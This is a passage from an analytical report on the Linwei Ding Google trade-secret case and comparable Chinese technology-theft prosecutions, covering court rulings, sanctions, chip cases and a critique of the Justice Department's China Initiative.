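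Boome answered that a jury could find that Ding had formed his plan to partner with state bodies as early as May 2022. Another prosecutor, Molly Priedeman, argued that the uploads and the December download were one continuing crime, with the "same trade secrets, same scheme, same goal".

Boome's answer is hard to accept. In May 2022 Ding was talking to a private startup about a salaried job, and the reported messages from that period are about salaries, chips and investors, with no mention of a state customer. To find that the plan existed that early, jurors would have had to infer it from the pitches of late 2023, even though Ding did not yet have a company in May 2022.

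The continuing-crime argument is considerably better. When Ding downloaded the files in December, he had recently applied to the talent program and was courting state customers, so the alleged intent would have coincided with the taking. But Chhabria said prosecutors had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft. Fondo agreed, and said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

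Prosecutors might also have charged possession up to the day of the search, as in Dongfan Chung's case. Ding's indictment did allege possession, and Ding still had the files in December, but all the counts ended in April. So the espionage case failed partly because of how prosecutors framed it. The ruling did not decide whether a jury could properly have convicted Ding of economic espionage for what he did that December.

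On August 20 Chhabria entered a judgment of acquittal on the seven espionage counts, finding that no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. Timing was one of his reasons, but he also wrote that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The evidence from September to December 2023 suggested only that Ding had developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government".

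Chhabria also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He had found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup going. Adams and Brown (2026), two lawyers writing about the ruling, observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that such incompetence can undercut proof of intent, presumably because a man who improvised everything else is unlikely to have planned a year and a half in advance to supply the Chinese state.

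The remark about making money is open to challenge. It resembles Judge Ware's distinction in the NetLogic case between benefiting China and benefiting from it, which is hard to maintain when the state is a customer. If Sugon had paid Zhisuan for a working supercomputer, the sale would have benefited Sugon as well as Zhisuan. The appeals court in Xiaoqing Zheng's case accepted that someone can intend both to get rich and to benefit a government. That decision does not bind courts in California, but a government lawyer would certainly cite it. The timing argument is the firmer basis for the acquittal, since it holds even if all of Ding's autumn pitches count as offers to benefit the state.

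### The sentence and the appeals

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They argued that federal sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that Ding had intended one, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors had relied on a theory of intended loss, which the defense cited Chhabria's low opinion of the startup to rebut.

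On September 1, Chhabria gave Ding a harsher sentence than the defense wanted. He sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller, who covered the sentencing for MLex, reports that Ding was also fined $2,500, but Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

The missing day may matter to Ding, who is a Chinese citizen with a green card. Under American immigration law, a theft conviction can count as an "aggravated felony" if the sentence is at least a year, which makes a noncitizen much easier to deport.

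Each theft count carried up to ten years, so the sentence was light. It was about a quarter of the 48 months given to Hanjuan Jin, the Motorola engineer, who was also acquitted of espionage but whose judge still counted the foreign link against her at sentencing.

By October, Ding was appealing his conviction, MLex reported. If he wins, even the theft convictions could be overturned. A government appeal on the espionage counts can succeed without a second trial, because a jury convicted him on those counts and the appeals court would only need to restore its verdict.

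### Sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On October 19, 2026, two months after the acquittal, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus investment funds and a related partnership. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023.

The act requires the president to report regularly to Congress on foreigners who have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, and to sanction those he names. It also covers anyone who gives such a theft significant financial, material or technological support. The theft must pose, or be reasonably likely to pose, a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property*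 (2023).

That test does not require a link to a foreign government. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the State Department first used the act in February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian broker, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies over trade secrets stolen from an American firm. The acquittal therefore did not legally prevent sanctions in Ding's case, and the sanctions are not evidence that he worked for Beijing.

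The restrictions are severe for an investment firm. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, froze the MiraclePlus funds' property under American jurisdiction and prohibited nearly all transactions with them, apart from importing goods (*Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations*, 2026). Americans may not buy significant amounts of the funds' equity or debt. OFAC also issued a license for winding down existing dealings.

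The sanctions against MiraclePlus seem to conflict with the criminal case. At trial, prosecutors presented the incubator as a target of Ding's deception, which included a fake reference and a misleading video. The State Department treated it as a participant or supporter because it had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. Both descriptions could be accurate. MiraclePlus may have believed that Ding was a senior figure at Google and also heard him publicly promise to replicate Google's platform. It signed the investment agreement on November 20, 2023, months after the uploads but before the December download. No court has decided whether it knew that he had taken any files.

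The State Department's finding that the theft was "significant" also differs in tone from Judge Chhabria's finding that it was feeble. The two are compatible if the department was judging the technology's importance and Chhabria was judging the thief.

The announcement left some readers with an outdated picture of the case. VOA Chinese, the Chinese-language service of the US government's broadcaster, introduced Ding as a man convicted of economic espionage in January, although a court had thrown out that conviction two months before the announcement. By contrast, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), a report on the State Department's statement by the Indian news agency IANS, refers to a jury conviction for stealing confidential Google technology, which the August ruling left standing.

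China's commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" the sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also said that Chinese progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets, but Ding's case can't support a claim that broad. At most, the trial record shows that the files in this case contributed nothing, since Ding never built a product with them.

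### How far the Chinese state was involved

No reported evidence suggests that a Chinese official ordered the theft. No official is known to have specified a Google design to steal, paid for one or received one. The recruiter was looking to fill jobs, and Yuan, who asked about Google's internal website, ran a private company. American courts have limited access to evidence held in China, so the lack of evidence is not conclusive. But the FBI had Ding's devices and accounts, and the trial exhibits included many of his private messages with associates in China. If an official had been directing him, some trace would probably have turned up in those records.

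The argument that the state encouraged Ding is stronger for some acts than others. It is weak for the uploads of 2022 and early 2023, which look like private theft. Beijing's national AI plan was public, and Ding surely knew that the government wanted advanced computing, but so did every engineer in the field, and he was pursuing a private salary and then private investment at the time.

By December 2023, Ding's plan included official rewards. He had asked a Shanghai district for support, and by his account a state-owned enterprise had offered him money on the condition that Lu took part. If he downloaded the files that month partly because of those prospects, the download was state-encouraged in the sense used here, though the officials involved may have thought they were dealing with an honest expert. Under David Shedd's theory of a decentralized, whole-of-society strategy, even the earlier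 uploads would be part of Beijing's design. Ding's record offers little support for that theory, because the Chinese companies and investors he approached first mostly turned him away.

No state body on Zhisuan's list is known to have seen Google's files. The FBI conducted its search a day before Ding's flight to Beijing, so nobody can tell whether Lingang or Sugon would have accepted technology based on the files or asked where it came from.

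## Chip trade-secret cases and cases run by Chinese intelligence officers

Prosecutors at Ding's trial did not identify any Chinese official who had asked for Google's files. Prosecutors in a few other American cases did identify an official who had requested information, and in the clearest case that official was the defendant.

### Yanjun Xu and General Electric's fan blades

Yanjun Xu joined the Ministry of State Security (MSS) in 2003 and became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu provincial bureau, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), an appeals court opinion, describes his efforts to do so between 2013 and 2018.

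Engineers tied to state-owned aviation companies or to an aeronautics university in Nanjing first told Xu which technology they wanted. Xu and other officers then invited foreign experts, generally people with some connection to China, to give a talk there. They paid for the trip and added a fee afterward. The local engineers met the visitor, then judged how valuable the information was and what to ask for next. Xu often called himself Qu Hui, a director of a provincial science association. His targets worked for Honeywell, Boeing, the French engine maker Safran and other companies.

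According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, MSS officers took some visiting speakers to dinner while colleagues hacked or copied the computers in the speakers' hotel rooms. Xu also recruited insiders at the French company's factory in China, and in 2013 he told one to plant malware on a French colleague's computer.

The most complete record is about David Zheng, who worked on composite fan blades at GE Aviation. He was not involved in the Xiaoqing Zheng turbine case.

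1. In March 2017, a man who gave his name as Chen Feng, of the Nanjing university's international office, contacted Zheng through LinkedIn. He invited Zheng to speak and suggested composite materials in aircraft engines as the subject.
2. Zheng replied that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he downloaded five export-controlled GE training files to his own computer.
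3. In China, Chen introduced him to "Qu Hui" and gave him $3,500 for his travel and his talk. Xu told him he was welcome to come back.
4. In November 2017, the FBI interviewed Zheng, who agreed to cooperate.
5. In January 2018, Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information. GE and the FBI arranged for him to receive a two-page document with a label warning that it was proprietary.
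6. In February, Xu asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer. He then asked Zheng to bring the computer to Europe, with the files also copied to a portable drive.
7. On April 1, Xu went to Belgium to meet Zheng, and Belgian police arrested him. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and a supply of blank memory cards.

The FBI controlled Zheng's side of the exchange from late 2017, so Xu made his last requests in response to bait, but he decided what to ask for. Agents also recovered a photo with a handwritten note containing detailed questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades.

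A jury convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors had joined several unrelated schemes into one conspiracy. The court disagreed because the indictment described a single five-year agreement to steal aviation secrets. The case is therefore evidence of a standing program rather than one officer's approach to one engineer.

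Xu also ran an agent in the United States, Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago. He registered Ji as an overseas MSS agent in January 2014 and gave him the names of at least nine potential recruits. Ji later joined the US Army. His convictions, listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency*, include one under § 951, the foreign-agent law that requires proof of a foreign official's direction or control. President Biden granted both men clemency before they had served their full terms, in the November 2024 exchange that freed three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

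The Xu case is about as strong as proof of state direction gets, but it concerns jet engines rather than AI. No other company had managed to duplicate GE's fan module, and Xu's customers wanted it so that China could build its own engine, which was an effort to catch up. Davis traces the requests to aviation companies and a university, but not to anyone above them.

### DuPont's white pigment and the Pangang companies

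The longest-running case against state-owned firms concerned titanium dioxide, a white pigment with many commercial uses. DuPont made it by an efficient method called the chloride route, which Chinese companies had been unable to develop.

The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* summarizes the indictment. Chinese officials made the chloride route a development priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California. Liew recruited DuPont employees to take the company's secrets. Between 1998 and 2011 he signed contracts worth about $28 million with Pangang Group, a state-owned enterprise, and its subsidiaries, which allegedly used the information to design production lines.

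A jury convicted Liew of economic espionage in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison. The verdict did not settle whether the buyers, Pangang and three subsidiaries, were guilty. Prosecutors had charged them in 2012, in the first use of the Economic Espionage Act against an enterprise owned by the Chinese government.

For years the Pangang companies did not have to answer the charges because the government could not validly deliver the summons. Judges ruled that handing it to an American affiliate was not enough, and the federal courts changed their rules in 2016, partly in response. The companies then claimed foreign-state immunity. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2021 because China held no direct majority stake in them, and rejected a second version in 2025 because the companies had not shown that they performed functions like a government agency's.

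As those rulings show, the immunity statute defines "foreign instrumentality" much more narrowly than the espionage statute does. Pangang's ties to the state could therefore be close enough for a theft on Pangang's behalf to count as espionage, but not close enough to give it immunity. A conviction for stealing on behalf of an instrumentality may thus be weak evidence of what the government itself wanted.

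The trial began on July 7, 2026. It was due to last a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. On July 13, prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the charges with prejudice, which bars prosecutors from bringing them again, and she agreed the same day.

Prosecutors gave no reason in their notice. Sidley points to the difficulty of proving decades-old, cross-border conduct, which is plausible but only an outside inference. Diplomacy is another possible reason. Semafor's *US companies are still targets of China espionage, court developments show* (2025) had reported the previous November that the Trump administration's focus on trade had drawn Washington's attention away from espionage, but no public evidence connects that to the dismissal.

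Liew's conviction stands, and the contracts are good evidence that state-owned companies paid for the technology. The claim that officials in Beijing started the effort is weaker, since no court has tested it in a case against the companies. Even if it is true, officials chose the target in the early 1990s because Chinese industry could not make a good white pigment, a reason unrelated to AI.

### A university and a health agency as beneficiaries

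Hao Zhang's case is closer to the chip industry. Zhang worked for Skyworks and his associate Wei Pang worked for Avago. Both companies make radio-frequency filters, which let a phone separate one signal from the many around it and also have military uses. In 2009 the two men left their jobs and became professors at Tianjin University, a state institution. Prosecutors alleged that university officials had visited them in California in 2008 and agreed to support a factory, and that the university then formed a company with them to make the filters.

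Federal agents arrested Zhang on May 16, 2015, as he entered the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Professors Among Six Defendants Charged with Economic Espionage*. He was the only one of the six defendants to stand trial. Judge Edward Davila convicted him of economic espionage, theft of trade secrets and conspiracy after a four-day trial without a jury, according to the department's *Chinese Citizen Convicted Of Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, and Conspiracy*. Zhang received an 18-month sentence.

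According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Davila found that Zhang intended to start a business in China with the stolen information and knew that the business would benefit Chinese instrumentalities, including the university. Davila did not need to find that anyone in government had asked for the secrets. Zhang's link to the state was still much firmer than Ding's, because Tianjin University was already a partner in the venture, while Ding was still looking for state backers and customers.

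Xu Jiaqiang, a software developer unconnected to the MSS officer, took source code from his former employer, IBM. The code let many servers share work on the same files, so it had something in common with Google's cluster software. He pleaded guilty to economic espionage and theft and was sentenced to five years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret*, he intended to benefit the National Health and Family Planning Commission, then China's health ministry. He was also willing to supply the code to undercover FBI agents posing as the founders of a start-up, which looks more like selling to whoever would pay than serving a national plan.

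### Micron's memory designs

The Fujian Jinhua case looks more like part of a national plan. Chinese state investors founded the company in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. According to the American indictment, the Chinese government had made DRAM a priority because no Chinese company could yet produce it. Micron, an American company, was one of the few companies able to make it.

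Jinhua paid United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop the technology. Prosecutors said that Stephen Chen, who had run Micron's subsidiary in Taiwan, moved to UMC, arranged the deal with Jinhua and hired engineers from Micron. One of them, Kenny Wang, allegedly took more than 900 of Micron's files. Chen later took charge of Jinhua's memory factory.

The Justice Department unsealed the charges in November 2018, on the day it announced the China Initiative. UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. It also promised to help with the case against Jinhua, and in return prosecutors dropped the espionage counts against it.

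Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 after a trial without a jury. She found too little evidence that Jinhua had misappropriated Micron's data or that UMC had purposely passed the data on.

The Jinhua acquittal is almost the reverse of Ding's case. Jinhua was a state-backed company, so its connection to a government was easy to show, but prosecutors failed to prove that the secrets had reached it improperly. A client that pays a contractor for a working process may never learn where the process came from, and may prefer not to. The record is therefore consistent with Jinhua knowing everything about the origin of the process, or nothing.

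The Commerce Department had already cut Jinhua off from American chipmaking equipment in October 2018, and the company's plans for mass production stalled. The department did not need proof of theft to do this. Jinhua settled a separate lawsuit with Micron two months before the verdict.

If officials only funded a memory-chip company and set it an urgent goal, the theft was state-encouraged. The theft was also an attempt to make a product that American, Korean and Taiwanese factories had made for decades.

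### Memory and advanced chips from South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan have more to lose than the United States in some parts of the chip industry, and their prosecutors have also brought cases.

The Korean cases mostly concern memory chips. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager, surnamed Kim, to seven years for taking DRAM production technology to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company started with money from the city of Hefei. In December 2025, prosecutors indicted ten more people over a newer generation of Samsung's memory. They said one engineer had copied hundreds of production steps by hand, which would leave no download record.

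In 2023, prosecutors charged Choi Jin-seog, a former executive at Samsung and its rival SK Hynix, with using Samsung's plans to design a copy of one of its factories in the Chinese city of Xi'an. Police later accused him of taking memory technology to Chengdu Gaozhen, a company he had set up with backing from the city of Chengdu. He has denied wrongdoing.

In these cases a city government invested, and the people who brought the technology wanted high salaries or a company to run. The Korean charges do not show what the cities knew, because under the law on industrial technology prosecutors have to prove only that the defendant intended the secrets to be used abroad.

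Taiwanese prosecutors acted against UMC and its engineers in 2017, a year before American prosecutors did. They also charged an engineer at TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, with copying process files to take to a new job at Shanghai Huali, a state-owned chipmaker. More often, Taiwanese authorities have pursued Chinese companies for recruiting engineers. In March 2025 they announced investigations of 11 companies suspected of illegally poaching engineers. They said that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had used a company registered in Samoa to open an office in Taiwan under the guise of foreign investment.

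SMIC's disguised recruiting office is evidence of the company's intent, and SMIC has large state shareholders. But hiring people for what they know is an old and mostly lawful way to catch up. SMIC had to disguise the office because Taiwan restricts Chinese investment in chips, and the disguise is little evidence of who in Beijing, if anyone, approved it.

### Apple's car project

Prosecutors charged three engineers on Apple's abandoned self-driving car project after they arranged or sought work with Chinese competitors, but did not accuse any of them of economic espionage.

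Xiaolang Zhang told Apple in 2018 that he was leaving to join XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. Apple found that he had downloaded confidential files, including the schematics of a circuit board for Apple's car project, and FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport before a flight to China. He pleaded guilty to theft and was sentenced to 120 days in prison. XPeng said it had no indication that he had given it any Apple material.

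Jizhong Chen, arrested in January 2019, had thousands of Apple files and had applied to a Chinese company working on self-driving cars. Weibao Wang accepted a job with the American subsidiary of another Chinese company more than four months before he left Apple. Agents searched his home in 2018, and he flew to Guangzhou that night. Prosecutors announced charges against him in 2023, when he was still in China.

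Self-driving cars depend on AI, so these cases belong in any account of stolen AI technology. They are also the most ordinary cases in the group. Engineers who take files to impress a new employer are familiar in Silicon Valley, and no one has identified an official who encouraged these three.

Some analysts would count them as service to the state anyway. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that because China has a national strategy of merging military and civilian technology, any know-how given to a Chinese entity can be assumed to strengthen China militarily. That may be a reasonable precaution for a company deciding what to protect, but it is useless for interpreting court cases because it does not distinguish Xiaolang Zhang's circuit board from the engine designs that an MSS officer traveled abroad to collect.

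### Chip cases since 2025

Newer American cases more often involve smuggling chips than stealing designs. In November 2025, federal prosecutors indicted two Americans and two Chinese citizens over an alleged smuggling scheme worth about $4 million, according to Semafor. The following month, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced AI chips. Smuggling breaks export law even when no trade secret is involved. A smuggler can make a good profit without any official's help because American controls have made the chips scarce in China.

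In one theft case from these years, the defendant had repeatedly applied to Chinese talent programs since 2014. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to trade secret theft, not economic espionage, for taking more than 3,600 files from his employer, including designs for chips used in sensors that detect missile launches.

Press reporting on the MSS could change how we read the smuggling cases. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that the MSS had set up a working group under its chief, Chen Yixin, to acquire advanced chips and gather intelligence on the chip industry. According to The Hitavada's summary of the report, *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), the campaign to overcome Western export controls has run for at least two years and includes helping Chinese companies smuggle chips. The report's sources are current and former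 security officials from Asia, Europe and the United States.

If the report is right, it shows a central Chinese agency directing the acquisition of AI technology, which the court cases do not. That would be stronger evidence of intent than any of the prosecutions. It would not quite establish an intent to race, though, because a government might want to get around export controls only to keep its own industry supplied. No document from the group has become public.

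### The allegation about Nvidia's chief executive

In late October 2026, the New York Times reported that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, through Alice Huang, a top executive at the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). The two are not related. *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) describes the claim, reported by November 7, that the MSS had recruited Alice Huang.

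The allegation rests on officials who spoke anonymously. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang, and reporters have been unable to reach her. Beijing calls the claims unsubstantiated and a smear, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Denies Spy Plot Allegations Involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Jensen Huang has admitted an affair, and Nvidia says no secrets were compromised.

*US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times, gives the most detail. Its sources said Huang was in touch with an MSS officer from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026, and that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry. During part of that time, Megaspeed was buying large numbers of Nvidia chips. Some went to Southeast Asian data centers that serve Chinese companies, and investigators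 suspect others were smuggled into China. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025 and that its business is lawful.

American agencies openly disagreed about the Alice Huang case two weeks after early coverage had treated it as settled. In that coverage, Tatlow's *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang*, published in Newsweek, said that the MSS seemed to have achieved a "massive intelligence coup". *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, said that the agencies agreed on the underlying facts but not on what they meant. The FBI had concluded that the intelligence does not show her to be an officer or an asset of Chinese intelligence. The CIA said the reporting does not clearly show that she held or passed on sensitive information, but left open the possibility of new evidence. A classified memo by Marco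 Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had reportedly said that the MSS recruited her, potentially as an asset.

The order of events matters here, as it did in Ding's case. American officials told congressional staff that the MSS may have been watching Alice Huang and sought information from her after her affair with Nvidia's CEO began, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*. Kanchwala, in *Love, Not Spying?*, reports that the officials also said they had no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed her to spy on him. That would suggest the ministry was trying to exploit a relationship it had discovered, not one it had planned. It would still be evidence that Chinese intelligence wanted information about Nvidia, whether or not she provided any.

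According to AsiaOne, the CIA assessed that she was in contact with the MSS because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate. Others in Washington cite that law as grounds for suspicion, but the CIA used it as an innocent explanation, or at least a less guilty one. A Chinese businesswoman who takes a call from the MSS may have had little choice, so the call alone does not make her a spy.

Jensen Huang resigned in November and returned to his post later that month, after President Trump pushed for his reinstatement.

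### The cases compared

The table sorts the main cases by how far the public evidence supports a state role, which is not always what prosecutors charged. The cases with good evidence of state direction concern aircraft, the space shuttle and a pigment. In the AI and chip cases, the evidence supports state encouragement at most.

| Case | Technology | Intended recipient | State involvement | Outcome |
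|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yanjun Xu | Jet engines | State aviation companies | Directed; he was an MSS officer | Convicted in 2021; 20 years; clemency in 2024 |
| Dongfan Chung | Space shuttle and aircraft | Officials of the aviation ministry | Directed, mainly in the 1980s | Convicted; 188 months |
| Walter Liew | White pigment | Pangang companies | Probably directed; state firms paid him | Convicted in 2014; 15 years |
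| Pangang companies | White pigment | The companies themselves | Alleged direction, never decided | Dismissed with prejudice in 2026 |
| Hao Zhang | Radio filters | His company and Tianjin University | Encouraged; the university was a partner | Convicted in 2020; 18 months |
| Xiaorong You | Drink-can linings | A venture with a Chinese company | Encouraged by grants | Convicted in 2021; appeals court ordered a new sentencing |
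| Xiaoqing Zheng | Turbine seals | His own companies in China | Encouraged by grants | Convicted of conspiracy |
| UMC | DRAM | Fujian Jinhua | Encouraged; a state-backed client paid | Pleaded guilty to theft in 2020; $60 million fine |
| Fujian Jinhua | DRAM | The company itself | Encouraged; its knowledge unproven | Acquitted in 2024 |
| Kim, formerly of Samsung | DRAM | CXMT | Encouraged at most | Seven years in 2025 |
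| Xu Jiaqiang | Server software | China's health ministry | No public evidence of a request | Pleaded guilty; five years |
| Hanjuan Jin | Phone network software | Herself, for a job with a military supplier | Apparently private | Convicted of theft only; 48 months |
| Linwei Ding | AI data centers | His own start-up | Private at first, possibly encouraged by December 2023 | Theft convictions stand, espionage convictions set aside; both sides are appealing |
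| Xiaolang Zhang | Self-driving car | Himself, for a job at XPeng | Private | Pleaded guilty to theft; 120 days |

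## The China Initiative and the charge of inflated prosecutions

The Justice Department counted several of these theft cases, including those against Yanjun Xu and UMC, as part of its China Initiative. It also counted cases against university scientists who were not accused of theft. Many of those cases failed, and critics cite them as proof that prosecutors inflated the Chinese threat.

### The goals and the pressure for cases

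When Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on November 1, 2018, he promised to identify the most important trade-secret cases, give them enough resources and conclude them quickly. John Demers, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, led the program with five US attorneys and a senior FBI official. The department's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) lists ten goals, only one of which was specifically about trade-secret cases. Others concerned foreign investment, unregistered lobbying for China, telecoms supply chains and bribery by Chinese companies that compete with American ones.

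Another goal of the China Initiative was a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers who were being "coopted into transferring technology". It therefore targeted scientists from the start, though its stated concern was technology transfer rather than incomplete paperwork.

The Initiative created no new crime. Marc Raimondi, a former Department of Justice press officer, explained in a 2021 email, which the department later released, that a trade-secret case counted as part of the Initiative if it had a link to China. Lewis (2020), a law professor, found no earlier department initiative named after a country in her research for *Criminalizing China*. She accepted that the department was "not making up a threat", but objected that the label grouped cases with a real link to the Chinese state with others that merely had something Chinese about them.

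Demers wanted all 94 US attorney's offices to bring cases. He told Politico in April 2020 that one a year would be great, and he reassured offices with none that "you'll get there next year". Between that February and June, the FBI's count of active China-related investigations rose from about 1,000 to more than 2,000. In PBS's *Why DOJ is prioritizing legal action against China over alleged espionage*, Demers said the point was to focus prosecutors across the country on a threat he saw daily in intelligence briefings. Lam (2021), a former US attorney in San Diego, warned in *Commentary by Carol Lam for the Committee of 100* that an announced initiative puts prosecutors under pressure to find cases that fit it.

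Trade-secret theft is unevenly spread around the country. Of 190 Economic Espionage Act cases collected in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), 75 were in California and 19 were in New York, the next highest state. Most districts have few companies with secrets worth stealing, but nearly all have a university with federal grants. A prosecutor in one of these districts who wanted a China case would probably have found an academic with an undisclosed post in China sooner than a theft of trade secrets.

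### From a grant form to a criminal charge

Joining a Chinese talent program was generally legal in these years, and so was a part-time job at a Chinese university. The crime lay in hiding it from someone entitled to know. A typical case developed like this:

1. A scientist applies for a federal grant through his or her university. The funding agency asks about other jobs and grants, partly to check that the applicant has time for the work and that nobody else is already paying for it.
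2. The scientist leaves out a Chinese professorship or talent contract. Some of the contracts encouraged this.
3. Investigators find the post on a Chinese website, in a published paper or in the scientist's email, and ask about it.
4. Prosecutors charge the omission as a false statement, which carries up to five years in prison. To win, they must prove that the scientist knew the statement was false and that it was material, meaning capable of influencing a decision by the agency.
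5. If the application went by email or through a website, prosecutors can add wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years. They then have to prove a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property.

A scientist who denies the post in an interview can face another false-statement count. Prosecutors charged Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, before the Initiative began. They based one false-statement count on her answer "I think, 2011" about a meeting that took place in 2012. They later dropped all the charges.

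Nothing in this sequence requires a secret or a theft. It can also lead to charges over honest mistakes unless prosecutors are careful about intent, because universities and agencies had often given scientists vague instructions about which foreign activities to report.

### Four professors

**Anming Hu**, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, also had a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. The FBI first investigated him for espionage and found none. Congress has barred NASA since 2011 from funding joint work with China, and prosecutors accused Hu of hiding the post to get NASA money. A jury deadlocked in June 2021, and Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu that September for lack of evidence that he intended to deceive NASA, which had received the research it paid for.

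Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese ties from the Department of Energy and failing to report a foreign bank account. They pointed to $19 million from a university in Shenzhen, but MIT replied that the funding agreement was with MIT, not with Chen. A year later prosecutors dropped every charge. They admitted that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022). Energy Department officials had told them that the agency did not require the disclosures at issue.

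The case of **Franklin (Feng) Tao**, a chemist at the University of Kansas, took five years. Tao had not told his employer about a post at Fuzhou University under the Changjiang Scholars program. In April 2022 a jury convicted him of three counts of wire fraud and one false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud counts that September, finding that nobody had lost money or property because Tao had done the work the agencies paid for. In July 2024 an appeals court reversed the remaining conviction 2–1. The false statement was on a university conflict-of-interest form, and the majority found no evidence that it could have affected any federal funding decision.

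**Charles Lieber**, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, is the Justice Department's clearest success among the four. Through Thousand Talents, Wuhan University of Technology agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month, plus living and laboratory expenses. Lieber told Defense Department investigators that nobody had ever asked him to join the program. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of two false statements, two false tax returns and two failures to report a Chinese bank account. The judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in custody, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine.

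Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, say that the prosecutions of Hu and Tao turned employment and administrative matters into crimes. Their criticism is fair in both cases, and the courts largely agreed. It would not be fair in the case of Lieber, who lied to investigators and hid income from the tax authorities. The Wire China noted how differently people reacted to the arrests of Chen and Lieber; MIT's community was outraged on Chen's behalf.

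Lieber is not of Chinese descent, so ethnicity was not the only reason scientists came under suspicion. Prosecutors did not charge any of the four with taking a secret, and none of them worked mainly on AI. The cases are evidence about Chinese recruitment and American enforcement, but they provide almost no evidence of a race in AI, even where the defendant was guilty.

### Counting the cases

The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so nobody could say how many there were until journalists at MIT Technology Review built a database in late 2021. One of them described the method in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021). The team started with the press releases on the department's list, identified the defendants, and looked up their cases in PACER, the online archive of federal court records. It then added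 cases that officials had acknowledged as part of the Initiative but left off the list, such as Gang Chen's. The court documents sometimes did not match the press releases well.

The team found 77 cases against 148 individuals, 130 of whom were of Chinese heritage. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) also uses the figure of 148. Only 19 cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 were research-integrity cases, which made up about half of the new cases in 2020. The rest included hacking, export violations and smuggling.

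About a quarter of the people and institutions charged had been convicted by then. The rest cannot all be counted as failed prosecutions, because many defendants were awaiting trial or living in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The share of cases with a charge under the Act is more informative, because it shows that a program Sessions had introduced as an answer to "Chinese economic espionage" was mostly prosecuting other offenses.

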